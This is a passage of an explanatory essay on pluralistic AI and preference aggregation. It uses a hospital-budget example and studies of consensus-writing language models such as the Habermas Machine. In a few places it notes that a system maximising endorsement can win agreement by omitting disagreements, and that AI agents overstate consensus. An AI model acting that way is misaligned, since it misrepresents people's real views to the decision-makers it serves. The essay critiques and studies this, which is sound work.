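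Both designs need many ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict each juror's ratings, but warn that this may take a lot of data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide whose preferences to collect when a developer can't ask everyone about everything.

### Whether ratings can be compared

All this assumes that one juror's 5 means roughly the same as another's. Suppose juror 3 is a harsh marker, whose 1 for X means the same as a 4 from anyone else. If we correct it to 4, the geometric mean for X rises to 6.87 and X wins. Y still wins if we compare the lowest ratings, by 5 to 4.

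Jurors can also exaggerate. If juror 3's honest rating of X is 4, reporting a 1 instead makes Y win under the geometric mean. For Y to win under the mean, juror 3 would also have to raise the rating for Y, for example from 5 to 10. Under the lowest-rating rule, one very unhappy juror can block almost anything.

The rules require different kinds of comparison between jurors' ratings. For the mean, a one-point difference has to matter equally to everyone, but the ranking stays the same if one juror's ratings are all two points too low. The geometric mean gives the same ranking if we double all of one juror's ratings, but each juror's scale needs a meaningful zero. For the lowest rating, the levels themselves have to be comparable between jurors.

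Rankings avoid these requirements, because each juror only has to compare the actions with each other. But rankings, like votes, ignore how strongly people feel. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) tests several rules, including an intermediate one called quantile fairness, which is based on how high a policy stands in each person's own ordering of all possible policies. A budget might be better than 80% of the alternatives for one resident and 60% for another. The rule doesn't require a shared unit of satisfaction, but it still treats the same place in two people's orderings as equally important.

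The objection is strongest against the claim that a welfare function measures how well off people really are, and weaker if the hospital uses the function as a rule for treating people equally. Elections give everyone one vote without assuming that everyone cares equally about the result, and a hospital could give everyone the same ten-point scale for similar reasons. The hospital should choose the welfare function before it sees the ratings, then check whether plausible changes to individual scales would reverse the result. The objection makes little practical difference if they wouldn't, but in the example they would, so the board would have to defend its choice of rule openly.

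### Statements that divided groups accept

The hospital could also look for a proposal that everyone finds acceptable, instead of choosing between fixed ones. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a system at DeepMind to write such proposals. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and divided them into 746 small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements, a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with them, and a welfare function selected one. Members rated the resulting statements on a seven-point scale.

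People preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but the opinion writers hadn't been trying to find agreement. Group members started on different sides in about half of the rounds. In 40.8% of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers secretly left out some members' opinions to test whether the system was only writing statements that please people in general. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements, by 0.47 points, but rated their quality about the same.

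Agreement can mean dropping a participant's proposal while keeping the reasons for it, as in one published example about speed limits. The first participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits in some built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate, but that the group wanted stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution.

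Bakker and colleagues also compared the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest rating as welfare functions, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the statements. Perhaps a statement can be flexible enough to please most people under any of the three functions, whereas a choice between X and Y can't. The candidate statements may also have been too similar for the function to matter.

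Tessler, Bakker and colleagues developed the system further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It predicts how each member would rank the candidates and holds a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 people in total.

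In a comparison without the criticism round, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but weren't professionals. In the first main experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% before deliberation to 38.6% after it. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such increase.

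Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the initial majority grew more often than the minority did. Depending on the experiment, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Participants heard no experts, and the system doesn't check facts, so these shifts aren't evidence of informed judgement. A hospital could have residents hear a debate before they write their opinions.

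*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) proposes judging a statement by how well it serves the worst-off member of the group. It also looks for a lottery over statements that no subgroup could improve on using its proportional share of influence.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, calls comparing the strength of different people's preferences "questionable". It also treats large deliberations as a scalable oversight problem, because it is hard to check whether a statement reflects 1,000 opinions, and rewarding endorsement alone might produce short, bland statements. It considers using AI critiques or debate to help, and also splitting up the task, much as amplification does. The 1,000 people would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters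 of ten tables, then among the clusters.

Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but the views of small minorities might drop out early. If 10% of participants hold a view and seating is random, about 35% of the tables will have nobody who holds it, and most of the others will have only one or two. The statements passed up from each table should therefore include disagreements as well as common ground.

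### Whether agreement is a fourth criterion

The three forms of pluralism concern which views a system expresses. Endorsement seems to be a separate criterion, because it concerns whether people who hold those views can accept the same statement or action. It would be a poor replacement for the other three, because a system can increase endorsement by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

Some critics think aiming for agreement is a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) counts convergence as a failure when AI agents simulate a debate about values, since the purpose is to see where each perspective leads. It found that agents with minority values tended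 to give in to the majority's arguments, and that using a different language model for each perspective reduced false consensus.

Agreement among simulated residents is especially weak evidence. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

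Helping a minority be heard can also backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 groups in Korea, each with three senior members and one junior member. In one condition, an AI system paraphrased the junior member's private messages and mixed them with its own counterarguments to hide who wrote them. Participation rose, but junior members felt less safe and less satisfied. The senior members discounted messages that seemed to come from an AI, so the junior members felt ignored.

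Still, a town that has to act together needs a decision that the losing side can accept. Tessler and colleagues point out that people who don't fully agree with a statement may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They call this "settled disagreement", and it is compatible with Overton pluralism as long as the statement records what people still disagree about.

Suppose five residents consider two statements. The first calls for a balance between prevention and care, and all five endorse it. The second commits the hospital to the screening and records why two residents preferred the drug and one preferred the nurses, but only four endorse it. A system trained to maximise endorsement would write the first, even though the hospital couldn't use it to decide what to fund.

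A new check could distinguish these cases. After people endorse a statement, researchers would privately ask each person what it commits the hospital to fund and what that person would prefer to fund. If their answers to the first question differ, they have agreed only on the wording. If they all answer the first question with the screening, but some would still prefer the drug or the nurses, they have accepted a decision without giving up their own views.
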